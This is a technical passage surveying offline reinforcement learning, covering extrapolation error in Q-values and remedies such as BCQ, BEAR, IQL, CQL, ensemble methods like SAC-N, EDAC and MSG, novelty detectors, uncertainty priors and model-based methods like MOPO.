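Fujimoto and colleagues tested offline learning on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on three kinds of data. The first was the complete record of another agent's training, a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions for variety. The second was a million steps by a trained expert. The third was a growing record from which two agents learned at the same time, though only one of them acted and added to it.

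The offline agent performed much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three set-ups. The set-up in which they shared a dataset gives the clearest evidence, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet there was a large gap between them in every trial. When the collector wrongly preferred an action, it tried that action and the result was added to the data, but the offline agent never tested its own preferences.

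The researchers compared the value estimates with the returns that the agent's current policy collected starting from 100 recorded state-action pairs. The offline agents' estimates were unstable or diverged in all three set-ups, while the collector's estimates in the shared set-up remained stable. Expert data made the estimates diverge rapidly. The agent soon switched to actions that the expert never took, because the data contained no evidence that they were bad.

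*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports the same result with another algorithm, SAC, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The agent trained on expert data collected negative returns while its Q-values were very large and positive. More expert data did not help, so this was not ordinary overfitting to a small sample. The paper also compares data from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies. A standard algorithm often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. Random data are poor examples to copy, but they contain every kind of action, so few actions are out-of-distribution.

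*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) shows how large this effect can be on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah, SAC scored 30.5 when trained on data from a random policy and −1.9 when trained on expert data. Imitating the expert scored 107.

The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several algorithms on Atari games, which have only a few possible actions. The standard algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and the best performers were also those with stable value estimates.

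Some of these errors are visible without a separate uncertainty estimate. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so a Q-value of 5,000 must be wrong. But this check would miss a bias of 49.5 on an action worth 30, because the estimate would be 79.5. Comparing estimates with actual returns would reveal the bias, but that requires running the policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Both papers by Kumar and colleagues describe deciding when to stop training as an open problem, because offline learning has no simple equivalent of checking predictions on held-out data.

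### Staying near the data

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the data contain for that state, as Fujimoto and colleagues do in *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ). In a small environment with no randomness, this removes extrapolation error completely, since a single recorded transition shows exactly what an action does. The researchers prove that the learned policy is then at least as good as the one that collected the data, from any recorded state, provided that the data also show what happened next in each state they reach. It can be better, because it can combine the good parts of different recordings. For example, if one driver reached a junction quickly and another left it quickly, the agent can do both.

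With continuous states, the agent will hardly ever see the same state twice. BCQ therefore trains a *generative model*, a network that produces actions similar to those in the data for a given state. The agent draws n candidate actions from this model, adjusts each by at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. This is roughly imitation when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate.

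In the Hopper experiments and two similar tasks, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data collector every time, and its value estimates stayed stable. Trained on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise, BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy demonstrator, whereas plain imitation did poorly. When the researchers increased Φ on expert data, performance fell and the values became less stable, as one would expect if extrapolation is the cause. BCQ's stability also depends on its generative model. With slightly different settings, BCQ's values sometimes became unstable late in training on HalfCheetah, and Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the data.

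Kumar, Tucker and colleagues object that BCQ stays too close to the data policy. If a driver turned left or right at random at a junction, an agent that reproduces this behaviour will also turn at random, even when the data clearly show that left is better. Their method, BEAR, lets the agent choose any action that the data policy took with more than a small probability, without matching the policy's frequencies. In the example, the agent may always turn left, but it may not drive straight on, because the driver never did.

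They prove a bound on the loss from restricting the agent in this way. One part of the bound grows as the permitted policies move away from the data, and the other grows as the restriction excludes better policies. Loosening the restriction reduces the second part but increases the first, so no setting is best for every dataset. In experiments on a million steps of data from a half-trained agent, BEAR beat both BCQ and a standard algorithm by large margins, and BCQ often performed similarly to plain imitation. BEAR also learned from both random and near-optimal data, while BCQ did poorly on random data. But BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

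### Never evaluating an unseen action

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), avoids the maximum over actions altogether. It learns a state value V(s) alongside Q(s, a), and uses V in the target:

target = r + γ V(s′)

V(s′) should reflect the best action in s′, but IQL estimates it only from actions in the dataset. It does this by training V with a lopsided loss. If u is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s) for a recorded action, the loss is

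loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u²

where 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, and τ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. With τ = 0.9, a V that is too low for a recorded action costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. V therefore moves toward the better recorded actions.

Suppose three actions appear equally often in the data for a state, with Q-values of 0, 5 and 10. With τ = 0.5, V is their mean, 5. It rises to about 6.5 at τ = 0.7, 8.6 at 0.9 and 9.9 at 0.99. A mistaken Q-value of 40 for a fourth action that nobody took would not affect V, because the algorithm never uses it. In practice, few states recur exactly, so the network combines data from similar states.

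IQL then learns its policy by imitating recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(β × (Q − V)) so that better actions count for more. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains that β moves the learned policy between the data policy and one that always picks the best action.

The setting τ brings back a mild form of the original problem. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q-value among the recorded actions, which is likely to be too high if the estimates are noisy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and guarding against this noise. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ cut IQL's total score by 16%. But leaving out reward rescaling cut it by 17%, so such comparisons depend heavily on implementation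 details.

Gulcehre and colleagues go further and do not improve the policy during training. Their target uses the next action in the recording, so the network learns the value of the data policy. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value only after training. An overestimate can then lead to a poor choice, but it can no longer feed back into the targets. To reduce this risk, they add a penalty that ranks recorded actions, especially those from successful episodes, above all others. The method reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude and outperformed other offline methods on Atari games. However, a single improvement step does not guarantee the best policy in general.

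### Pushing down the values of unseen actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets the algorithm evaluate unseen actions but lowers their values. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = α × (mean Q of the policy's actions − mean Q of recorded actions) + ½ × mean of (Q(s, a) − target)²

All the averages are over recorded states. The first term lowers the values of actions that the current policy tends to choose and raises the values of actions in the data. If the policy tends to choose the recorded actions, the two effects cancel. The coefficient α controls the strength of the penalty.

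The most widely tested version replaces the mean Q of the policy's actions with log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions, a smooth approximation of the maximum. Suppose a recorded action has a Q-value of 5 and two unseen ones have 3 and 12. The penalty is then about 12 − 5 = 7, and 99.9% of the downward push falls on the action with 12. The method therefore lowers the highest value most, without having to identify which estimates are wrong, and training on the recorded data counteracts this if that action is in the dataset.

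Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the value CQL predicts for its policy in any recorded state is at most the true value. The safety margin depends on how far the policy departs from the data:

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) × (π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and π_data(a|s) is how often the data policy took it. A policy that copies the data has D(s) = 0. For a policy that always takes the same action in state s, D(s) is 1 if the data policy took that action half the time, 9 if it took it one time in ten, and 99 if it took it one time in a hundred. CQL lowers its estimate of the state's value by α × D(s) plus the discounted penalties from later states.

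The guarantee requires α to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the error from limited data. The required size depends on how noisy the environment is, and it falls with more data. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in every recorded state, so it covers rare actions better than absent ones. The policy also has to change slowly when it is trained alongside the Q-values, so the researchers gave it a lower learning rate than the Q-network. Their proofs cover tables, linear models and some simplified neural networks, but not the deep networks used in practice.

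The bound also applies only to the average over the policy's actions. CQL may still overestimate individual actions, particularly common ones, because the penalty's second part raises them. A stricter version without this part bounds every action, but its estimates are lower. The researchers compared the two versions and BEAR on Hopper by subtracting the policy's true value from the predicted one:

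| Hopper data | CQL | Stricter CQL | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | −7 | −157 | +4 |
| Half-trained agent's training record | −11 | −23 | +1,399 |
| Half-trained policy and expert | −43 | −151 | +66 |

CQL underestimated values on all three datasets, as intended, while BEAR overestimated them. Taking the lowest value from an ensemble of Q-networks also led to overestimates. On the half-trained policy's data, however, BEAR's error was smaller than CQL's, so a lower bound is not necessarily the most accurate estimate. Three datasets for one robot are limited evidence for a general guarantee.

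CQL outperformed other methods by the widest margin when the data came from several policies. On a mixture of random and expert data for a simulated walking robot, it scored 91, while the best other method scored under 3. With data from a single policy, it performed about as well as the best earlier methods.

### When pessimism goes too far

A penalty on unfamiliar actions can also discourage good ones, as the formula for D suggests. Suppose an expert produced half of the data and always took the same action in a state, while the other half almost never contains that action. Copying the expert there has a D of 1. If the expert produced only a tenth of the data, D rises to 9, although the action is just as good. Consistent with this, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data grew in two robot tasks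 with mixed random and expert data. The paper's remedy allows a set amount of departure from the data policy.

Because a network generalizes, lowering the estimate for an unseen action also tends to lower the estimates for similar actions, including good ones that the data covers well. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue that conservative training can make the values of recorded actions so low that the agent fails to find the best behaviour the data would support. They also argue that methods that never evaluate actions outside the data may learn values so close to those of the data policy that the agent can't improve on it. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that one method for predicting the whole range of possible returns uses a penalty that lowers all parts of that range uniformly.

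An agent that only needs to choose an action can use pessimistic values, even if they are all too low, as long as they rank the actions correctly. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, CQL makes the average estimated gap in value between recorded actions and the ones it penalizes larger than the true gap. But the ranking among recorded actions also matters, and it gets worse when the best of them is rare.

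Pessimism should also do little harm when the data cover good behaviour well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an idealized version that subtracts a penalty from each value estimate, with larger penalties where there are fewer data. If the data contain plenty of a good policy's actions, the estimates for those actions stay close to their true values, and the agent can find them even if there are no data on the alternatives. However, the agent will avoid good actions that the data cover poorly, and the data give it no reliable way to tell them from bad ones.

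Making the penalty follow the data this closely is difficult in practice. CQL's penalty depends on how high an action's value is and how common the action is, not directly on the estimate's error. Recent methods try to be more selective. Zhang, Fang and colleagues learn a distribution of Q-values from the recorded returns and lower only the values of actions where this distribution indicates high uncertainty. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) instead changes the action used in the target, moving it slightly toward nearby actions that score well even after a deduction for disagreement between two Q-networks. Both papers report better results on D4RL, but both methods depend on an uncertainty estimate that may itself be wrong.

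How much pessimism is necessary is still unsettled. *A Tutorial* says it is often necessary when the data cover only some states and actions. For online agents, it mentions that normalizing a network's internal features or occasionally resetting the network might replace pessimism. CQL is still a common reference point, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents CQL's penalty as a remedy for the same build-up of errors that the early experiments found.

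### Learning again after offline training

All these methods deal with unfamiliar actions in recorded states. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues point out that offline training never evaluates the Q-network in a state outside the dataset, but the finished policy may reach one. For example, a small steering error can put a car at an angle that no recorded driver experienced. An agent that continues to learn online can gather the missing data and correct its estimates.

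Switching to online learning often makes the agent worse at first. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) trained agents offline on six D4RL tasks with several methods, including IQL and either CQL or its variant Cal-QL, then continued training them online with SAC. Many agents' performance dropped immediately. More offline data did not solve this. In two environments, de Lara and Shkurti generated data with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Online training quickly undid what the agents had learned, even when there was enough data to learn an optimal policy offline.

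One explanation is that the agent starts to visit states and actions that the dataset covers poorly, and errors in the critic affect the policy before new data can correct them. De Lara and Shkurti propose another, that good offline and good online settings of the networks' weights are often separated by bad ones. They took the weights before and after online training and measured the reward at points on the straight line between them. On two of the three tasks examined, reward fell along the line for all the earlier methods. On the third, it rose steadily for three of the four methods tested, and those three also switched to online training without a drop. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because real training does not follow a straight line, as the researchers acknowledge.

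The SMAC method trains the critic so that its values slope upward toward actions common in successful recordings. Unfamiliar actions then get lower values, and the slope around them points back toward the data. SMAC agents switched to online learning without a drop in performance on all six tasks. On four of them, the total shortfall in reward from an optimal policy during online training was 34–58% smaller than with the best alternative.

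## Ensembles and novelty scores for Q-values

Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without estimating which of those values are wrong. An agent that could identify its unreliable Q-values could lower only those and still choose an action missing from its data if it predicted that action's value well. Researchers have tried to identify unreliable Q-values using disagreement between Q-networks, novelty scores, and networks that reconstruct actions. Many of these signals respond to unfamiliar actions, but there is less evidence that they track errors in value, and a good detector does not always lead to a better policy.

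### Subtracting disagreement from the estimate

The usual signal is disagreement within an ensemble of N Q-networks, which tends to be greater for actions missing from the data. The agent replaces each estimate with a *lower confidence bound*:

lower bound = mean − β × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the N estimates for one state and action, and β controls the degree of pessimism.

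Suppose five networks estimate the value of braking before a bend as 9.5, 9.8, 10, 10.2 and 10.5. Their estimates for accelerating, which no recorded driver did, are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Accelerating has the higher mean, 12 compared with 10. With β = 1, the lower bounds (the mean minus β standard deviations) are about 6.3 for accelerating and 9.7 for braking, so the agent brakes. If all five networks had estimated about 12 for accelerating, the agent would have accelerated despite the missing data, even if that shared estimate was wrong.

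A simpler rule takes the lowest of the N estimates. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two networks, 1.54 with ten, 2.25 with fifty and 3.04 with five hundred. The rule becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows, though at a decreasing rate, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse. With two networks and β = 1, the two rules are identical. Zhang, Huang and Zhang use these settings, so the bound in their method is the lower of two estimates. Their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty because two networks can easily agree by chance.

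### Up to 500 networks for a hopping robot

The standard SAC algorithm already takes the minimum of two Q-networks. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) increased the number to N and left the rest unchanged. In this method, SAC-N, the minimum is both the training target for every network and the value the policy is trained to maximize.

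They first checked whether the networks' value estimates differ more for unfamiliar actions. They trained ten networks on HalfCheetah data from a half-trained policy, then compared the estimates for that policy's actions with those for random actions. Throughout training, the estimates varied more for the random actions, and taking the minimum across networks lowered the values of those actions much more. Larger ensembles widened this difference. The test shows that the spread of estimates is larger for unfamiliar actions, but not that it is proportional to the error in their values. Random actions are also an easier case than the actions a policy in training is likely to move to first, which are close to the recorded ones.

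SAC-N nevertheless earned high returns. Across 18 datasets for three simulated robots, it averaged 84.5 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 16.2 for ordinary SAC. On Hopper data from a half-trained policy, SAC-N scored 100.3 and ordinary SAC scored 0.8.

Five or fewer networks were enough when the dataset was an agent's training record, which contains actions from many stages of learning, but some of the other Hopper datasets required between 200 and 500. An and colleagues traced this to the networks' slopes, or how each network's value changes with the action. Suppose two networks both value a recorded action at 10, and their slopes are 2 and 2.1. One unit away, they give 12 and 12.1. Taking the minimum barely lowers the estimate, so the unrecorded action looks better than the recorded one. If the slopes are instead 2 and −2, the networks give 12 and 8,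 and the minimum is 8, so the recorded action looks better.

Real actions have several dimensions, so the slopes have to differ in every direction. An and colleagues assume that the networks give the recorded action the same value, are roughly linear around it and have slopes scaled to length 1. They prove that if every pair of slopes has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, there is a direction in which the variance between the networks at distance k from the recorded action is at most k²ε/d, where d is the number of action dimensions. When the slopes are similar, the policy can therefore move in that direction with little penalty. A larger ensemble probably helps because it is more likely to include a network with a different slope.

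Their second method, EDAC, makes the slopes differ by adding a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + η × similarity between the networks' slopes at recorded actions

The similarity is 1 for slopes in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, and η sets the strength of the term. EDAC needed fewer than 50 networks on the Hopper tasks and averaged 85.2 over the 18 datasets. In a timing test on Hopper, it ran faster than CQL, while SAC with 500 networks was slightly slower than CQL and used over three times as much memory. The added term made the largest difference on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, where SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC scored 52.1.

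The disagreement between EDAC's networks is partly artificial, because the extra term spreads their values around every recorded action, whether or not the neighbouring actions are bad. The disagreement therefore reflects distance from the data as well as uncertainty about value. EDAC is still less restrictive than CQL in practice, because its policies chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL's did.

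Ensemble size is still a common complaint. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to perform stably. Zhang, Fang and colleagues object that ensembles often lack diversity and may need tens or hundreds of Q-values. Their method instead measures uncertainty by the spread of samples from a single generative model of recorded returns, although this spread may also include ordinary randomness in the returns.

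### How a shared target hides uncertainty

In SAC-N and EDAC, every network trains toward the same pessimistic target. Many earlier methods do the same. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that this can make values too high. They compare two targets for network i:

shared: target = r + γ × lower bound of Q(s′, a′)

independent: targetᵢ = r + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

With independent targets, each network in the ensemble learns from its own estimate of the next state's value. The agent subtracts the standard deviation of the ensemble's Q-values only when it improves its policy. This may seem less cautious, because no penalty lowers the values while the networks learn them.

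A simple example shows what can go wrong with a shared target. Suppose an action is a single number, the data contain actions 0 and 1, and each of three networks fits a line through its targets for these actions. All three have a target of 10 for action 0. Action 1 leads to an uncertain situation, for which their value estimates are 7, 10 and 13. The example leaves out rewards and discounting.

With independent targets, the three networks' lines have different slopes and give 13, 10 and 7 for the unrecorded action −1. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, so with β = 1 the lower bound is about 7.6. With a shared target, all three networks train toward 7.6 for action 1. Their lines then slope downward and all give 12.4 for action −1, so lowering the value of action 1 has raised the value of action −1. Because the three values are identical, their standard deviation is zero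 and the lower bound is also 12.4.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely wide neural networks. Let d be the variation in the networks' estimates at the next states that comes from their random starting weights. Let C describe how strongly the target for each recorded action affects those estimates. Repeated updates multiply the variation by B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, and the amounts subtracted are then

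independent: standard deviation of (B × d)

shared: B × (standard deviation of d)

With independent targets, the penalty is a standard deviation, which cannot be negative, so it never raises the value estimate. But B can contain negative numbers, so the penalty from shared targets can be negative and raise the estimate. B would contain negative numbers in the example, where lowering the value of action 1 raises that of action −1.

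The researchers simulated 1,000 small datasets with linear models and discarded those in which the values might diverge. In 221 runs, the shared target raised at least one estimate. Each dataset had only 25 transitions made of random numbers, so the result shows that the effect is easy to produce but doesn't show how common it is in real tasks.

The proposed remedy, MSG, uses independent targets and maximizes the mean of the ensemble's Q-values minus four or eight standard deviations. In some tasks, it also adds a penalty like CQL's. MSG was tested on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot receives a reward only at the goal. The training recordings show the robot running along various paths, so an agent has to combine parts of several to reach the goal.

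| Maze and recorded goals | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, hand-picked | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, random | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, hand-picked | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, random | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The most direct evidence comes from changing only the targets, a two-line code change. With shared targets, the agents failed completely in the mazes, whether they had 4 or 64 networks and whether the target used the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation. The results were less clear on 12 datasets for walking and running robots. With four networks, a shared minimum did as well as independent targets, but the shared mean-minus-deviation rule did worse than a single network. With 64 networks, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on seven of the 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed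 the same.

This is hard to reconcile with SAC-N, which also uses a shared minimum but improved with hundreds of networks on similar robots. The two implementations differ in many details, and the theory shows only that shared targets can fail. Shared targets may do more harm in the maze tasks because the only reward comes at the end, so uncertainty has to propagate back through many steps.

Independent networks can also predict the same wrong value. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG could need the CQL-style penalty when the data came only from an expert. They explain that an ensemble predicts the values of unseen actions from the data it has, and expert data contain no examples of bad actions. The penalty could also be needed for robots whose movements are chaotic, where small deviations hurt performance.

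Ensembles that needed less compute were much less reliable. Training 64 separate networks was about a ninth as fast as training one. An ensemble that shared all but the final layer was almost as fast as a single network, but it failed in the mazes with most settings, as did two other designs that saved compute. Sharing layers probably also makes the members' errors more alike.

### A novelty score that the policy could not follow

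Random network distillation computes a novelty score using only one trained and one frozen network. Agents that explore online often receive a bonus for novelty. An offline agent can instead subtract the novelty score from its value estimate, which researchers call *anti-exploration*.

Rezaeifar and colleagues tried this and found the score a poor signal for unseen actions. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) revisits their results and reports that the score could distinguish unseen actions well enough, but that the policy could not effectively reduce the score when the frozen network combined state and action naively, such as by joining them into one list of inputs. The paper instead uses FiLM, a technique in which one input rescales and shifts the features that the network computes from the other. The resulting method, SAC-RND, works without an ensemble.

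A novelty score can be a good detector but a bad training signal. Suppose the recorded drivers all steered at an angle of about 0.1, and the score is 0 near that angle and 1 everywhere else. It separates familiar from unfamiliar angles perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But a policy in training follows the slope of its objective, and at an angle of 0.5 the score is flat, so it doesn't push the policy to steer more or less. A score that rose gradually with distance from 0.1 would guide the policy back toward that angle, even if it were a less accurate detector.

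### Four detectors in a one-dimensional world

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of detecting unfamiliar actions in a task small enough to plot completely. An agent stands on a line between −10 and 10 and can move by up to one unit per step. Its reward is the negative of its distance from 0. The researchers made two datasets of 500,000 transitions each by adding random noise to the best action, up to 0.05 either way for "expert" data and up to 0.5 for "medium" data.

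Each detector gave a score to every combination of position and step:

- The ensemble consisted of five networks that predict the next state, and its score was the variance of their predictions.
- The Monte Carlo dropout detector used 20 runs of a Q-network, each with about a tenth of its units switched off.
- The *variational autoencoder*, a generative network trained on recorded actions, supplied a reconstruction score.
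- The diffusion model learned to remove noise from recorded actions. To score an action, the researchers added noise to it, let the model remove the noise in one step, and measured how far the result was from the original.

The diffusion model separated recorded from unrecorded actions across the whole range. The ensemble often gave low scores to unrecorded actions, and dropout was also unreliable. The autoencoder did better than both but worse than the diffusion model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues present these results as heat maps without numerical scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.

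They blame the ensemble's failure on confusion between epistemic uncertainty and randomness in the world. Another explanation seems at least as plausible. In this task, the next position appears to be the current position plus the step. The five networks could learn this rule and predict unrecorded steps correctly, and their predictions would then agree because they were all correct. The ensemble would fail to detect unusual actions, but its low disagreement would correctly indicate that its errors were small. It also predicted positions rather than values, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles of Q-networks such as SAC-N.

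If half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, an autoencoder may blend the two actions and reconstruct both as something closer to driving straight ahead. It may then give a low novelty score to driving straight ahead, which none of the drivers did. Diffusion models represent such separate groups of actions better.

On the standard robot datasets, the diffusion model also detected unfamiliar actions better than the autoencoder. In a numerical test of the diffusion model alone, the researchers copied 5,000 recorded actions and added normally distributed noise to each copy. They set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of recorded actions would exceed it.

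| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC | Altered actions detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.998 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.000 | 100% |

These robots' actions range from −1 to 1 in each dimension, so even the smallest noise level is a large change. At that level, the detector missed 42% of the altered actions despite its high AUROC. A policy that drifts gradually away from the data would produce subtler changes.

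The diffusion score also seems to measure mainly how rare an action is. On an artificial dataset with known probabilities, its correlation with rarity was 0.97. Rarity matters for an offline agent, but it is different from error in the Q-value.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Diaz-Bone and colleagues (September 2026) measured both, using networks that estimate values and their uncertainty, and found three problems. The estimated uncertainty can disappear in gaps between the data, learning values from later values can distort it further, and an exploring agent's networks can lose the ability to adapt as its search for novelty shifts.

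In the curve-fitting test where a ten-member ensemble's disagreement collapsed, the training data formed three tight clusters of 50 points, and the ensemble's predictions between the clusters were inaccurate. A common remedy is to give each member a *randomized prior*, a second network with fixed random weights whose output is added to the trainable network's output. The trainable network learns to cancel the prior near the data, but the cancellation should be incomplete elsewhere, so the members should continue to disagree there.

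This also failed with the usual type of random network. These networks were almost straight lines over the range of the test, so when the trainable part cancelled them at the clusters, it also cancelled them in between. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the priors with sums of random cosine waves, which are harder to cancel between the clusters because they rise and fall there. A setting called the length scale determines how quickly the waves vary.

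They also tested the methods on eight standard regression datasets, each time withholding the middle third of one input's range. AUROC measured whether uncertainty was higher for badly predicted points in the gap than for familiar points. The correlation measured whether uncertainty rose with prediction error over all test points.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
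| Ensemble without priors | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Usual random priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The best method for detecting the gap had the lowest correlation with error, while the plain ensemble had the highest correlation but the lowest AUROC. All the correlations were weak, so an agent that lowered its value estimates in proportion to any of these uncertainties would often penalize the wrong estimates.

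The second problem arises in *temporal-difference learning*, the general name for training a value estimate toward a reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Write the full estimate as f + g, where f is trainable and g is the fixed prior. Because g appears in both the estimate and its target, f has to learn as though the reward were

r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

If the true reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the prior is 0.3 for the current action and −0.5 for the next, the apparent reward is about 0.2. The prior therefore acts like random noise in the reward, and later updates spread this noise to other states.

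The modified loss, called TUD, trains three networks separately. A base network learns values from the true rewards alone, a corrector learns to cancel the prior on recorded actions, and a third network predicts how much uncancelled prior will remain in later steps under the policy. The uncertainty is the ensemble members' disagreement about the uncancelled prior, in current and later steps. Each member propagates its own uncancelled prior back from later steps, much as each network in MSG learns from its own target.

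To test this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a half-trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart and trained only its value networks, on two million steps of its behaviour. They chose 120 states, from common to very unusual, and estimated the true value of each by running the policy 16 times. With the standard loss, uncertainty was nearly the same in common and unusual states, and the values were slightly too high. With TUD, uncertainty fell in common states and stayed high in unusual ones. TUD also improved the AUROC and the correlation between uncertainty and actual value error at all five length scales tested. The paper plots these results as curves averaged over three runs.

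On a simulated running robot, TUD improved both measures only when the length scale was 2.5 or more. At small length scales, the standard loss led to large overestimates. Even on the cart task, TUD's value estimates were poor in some of the unusual states, and it improved the warning signal more than it improved extrapolation.

The result does not apply directly to SAC-N or MSG, which have no separate fixed prior that could leak into the reward. But their networks also disagree largely because of random starting weights, so a related problem is possible. The test also used a fixed policy, whereas an offline agent keeps changing its policy to reach higher estimates, which would exploit any remaining errors more.

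### Whether better detection raises returns

*Beyond Penalization* uses the diffusion detector as one part of an offline learning method called DOSER. When DOSER detects an unfamiliar action, a learned model predicts the state that would follow. The method penalizes the action if that state is also unfamiliar or has a lower value than the state reached by the best familiar action. Otherwise it gives the action a bonus. DOSER averaged 93.2 over nine robot datasets, and the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 93.0.

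Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that penalizes every action the diffusion model detects, which averaged 91.6. An earlier method, SVR, penalizes actions outside the range indicated by an autoencoder and averaged 91.4. The returns were almost the same even though the diffusion model was clearly the better detector in the separate tests. The two methods differ in other ways, however, so the comparison is not controlled. Treating detected actions differently according to their predicted consequences raised the average by a further 1.6 points.

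The researchers also used disagreement between five predictive models to reject doubtful predictions. This affected fewer than 5% of actions and did not noticeably improve results on HalfCheetah.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimates helped agents in online exploration. Their agent reached more of the environment than the alternatives in two of three tasks without rewards and matched the best of them in the third. It also earned the highest returns in two control tasks. Removing TUD reduced exploration in all three reward-free tasks. A false alarm only leads such an agent to make an unnecessary visit, whereas an offline agent that avoids a good action because of one never learns that the action was good.

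These methods are also difficult to use offline because their settings are chosen separately for each task or dataset. Ghasemipour and colleagues report MSG's results with the best β and penalty strength for each task. DOSER's alarm threshold ranges from the 60th to the 99th percentile of the scores on recorded actions, depending on the dataset. The best length scale for exploration was 1 in a maze and 7.5 for a running robot. Researchers can choose these settings by running the trained policies in a simulator, but someone with only a fixed dataset would have to decide how far to trust the uncertainty estimate before seeing whether it works.

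## Value errors when the agent trains inside a learned model

An offline agent can't test an unfamiliar action, but it can learn to predict the result. In *model-based* offline learning, the agent fits a model of the environment to its dataset and then practises inside that model. Researchers at first attributed the failures of this approach to errors in the model. A test published in 2024 showed that agents can fail even when the model is perfect, because they rely on value estimates that training never corrects.

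### Practising on imagined sequences

The *dynamics model* is a network, or usually an ensemble, that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. It learns from recorded outcomes, whereas a Q-network learns partly from its own estimates. The agent uses the model to generate *rollouts*, which are short imagined sequences that start from states in the dataset. At each step, the policy picks an action and the model predicts the result, and the policy then acts from the predicted state. A rollout ends after k steps, often only one to five. An actor-critic algorithm such as SAC then trains on a mixture of imagined and recorded transitions.

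Training inside a learned model lets the agent learn behaviour that nobody recorded. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of the HalfCheetah robot learning to run, but changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. The MOPO agent scored 4,017, while the best method without a dynamics model scored 1,070. In another test, a simulated ant trained on recordings of running straight ahead could learn to run at an angle of 30 or 45 degrees, but not 60 or 90.

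The agent can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose no recorded driver accelerated in a bend, and the model wrongly predicts that a car doing so stays on the road. In the model, accelerating gets the car home sooner, so training favours it. The resulting Q-values may be accurate for the model but far too high for the real road. Errors can also build up within a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one.

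In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a learned model without any safeguard. The agents' performance in the real environment improved at first, but on three of four simulated robots it could drop quickly after a few hundred training steps.

### Lowering the reward or ending the sequence

Yu and colleagues derive their safeguard from an exact expression for how much the model overstates a policy's return:

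return in model − true return = γ × sum of (V(predicted next state) − V(true next state))

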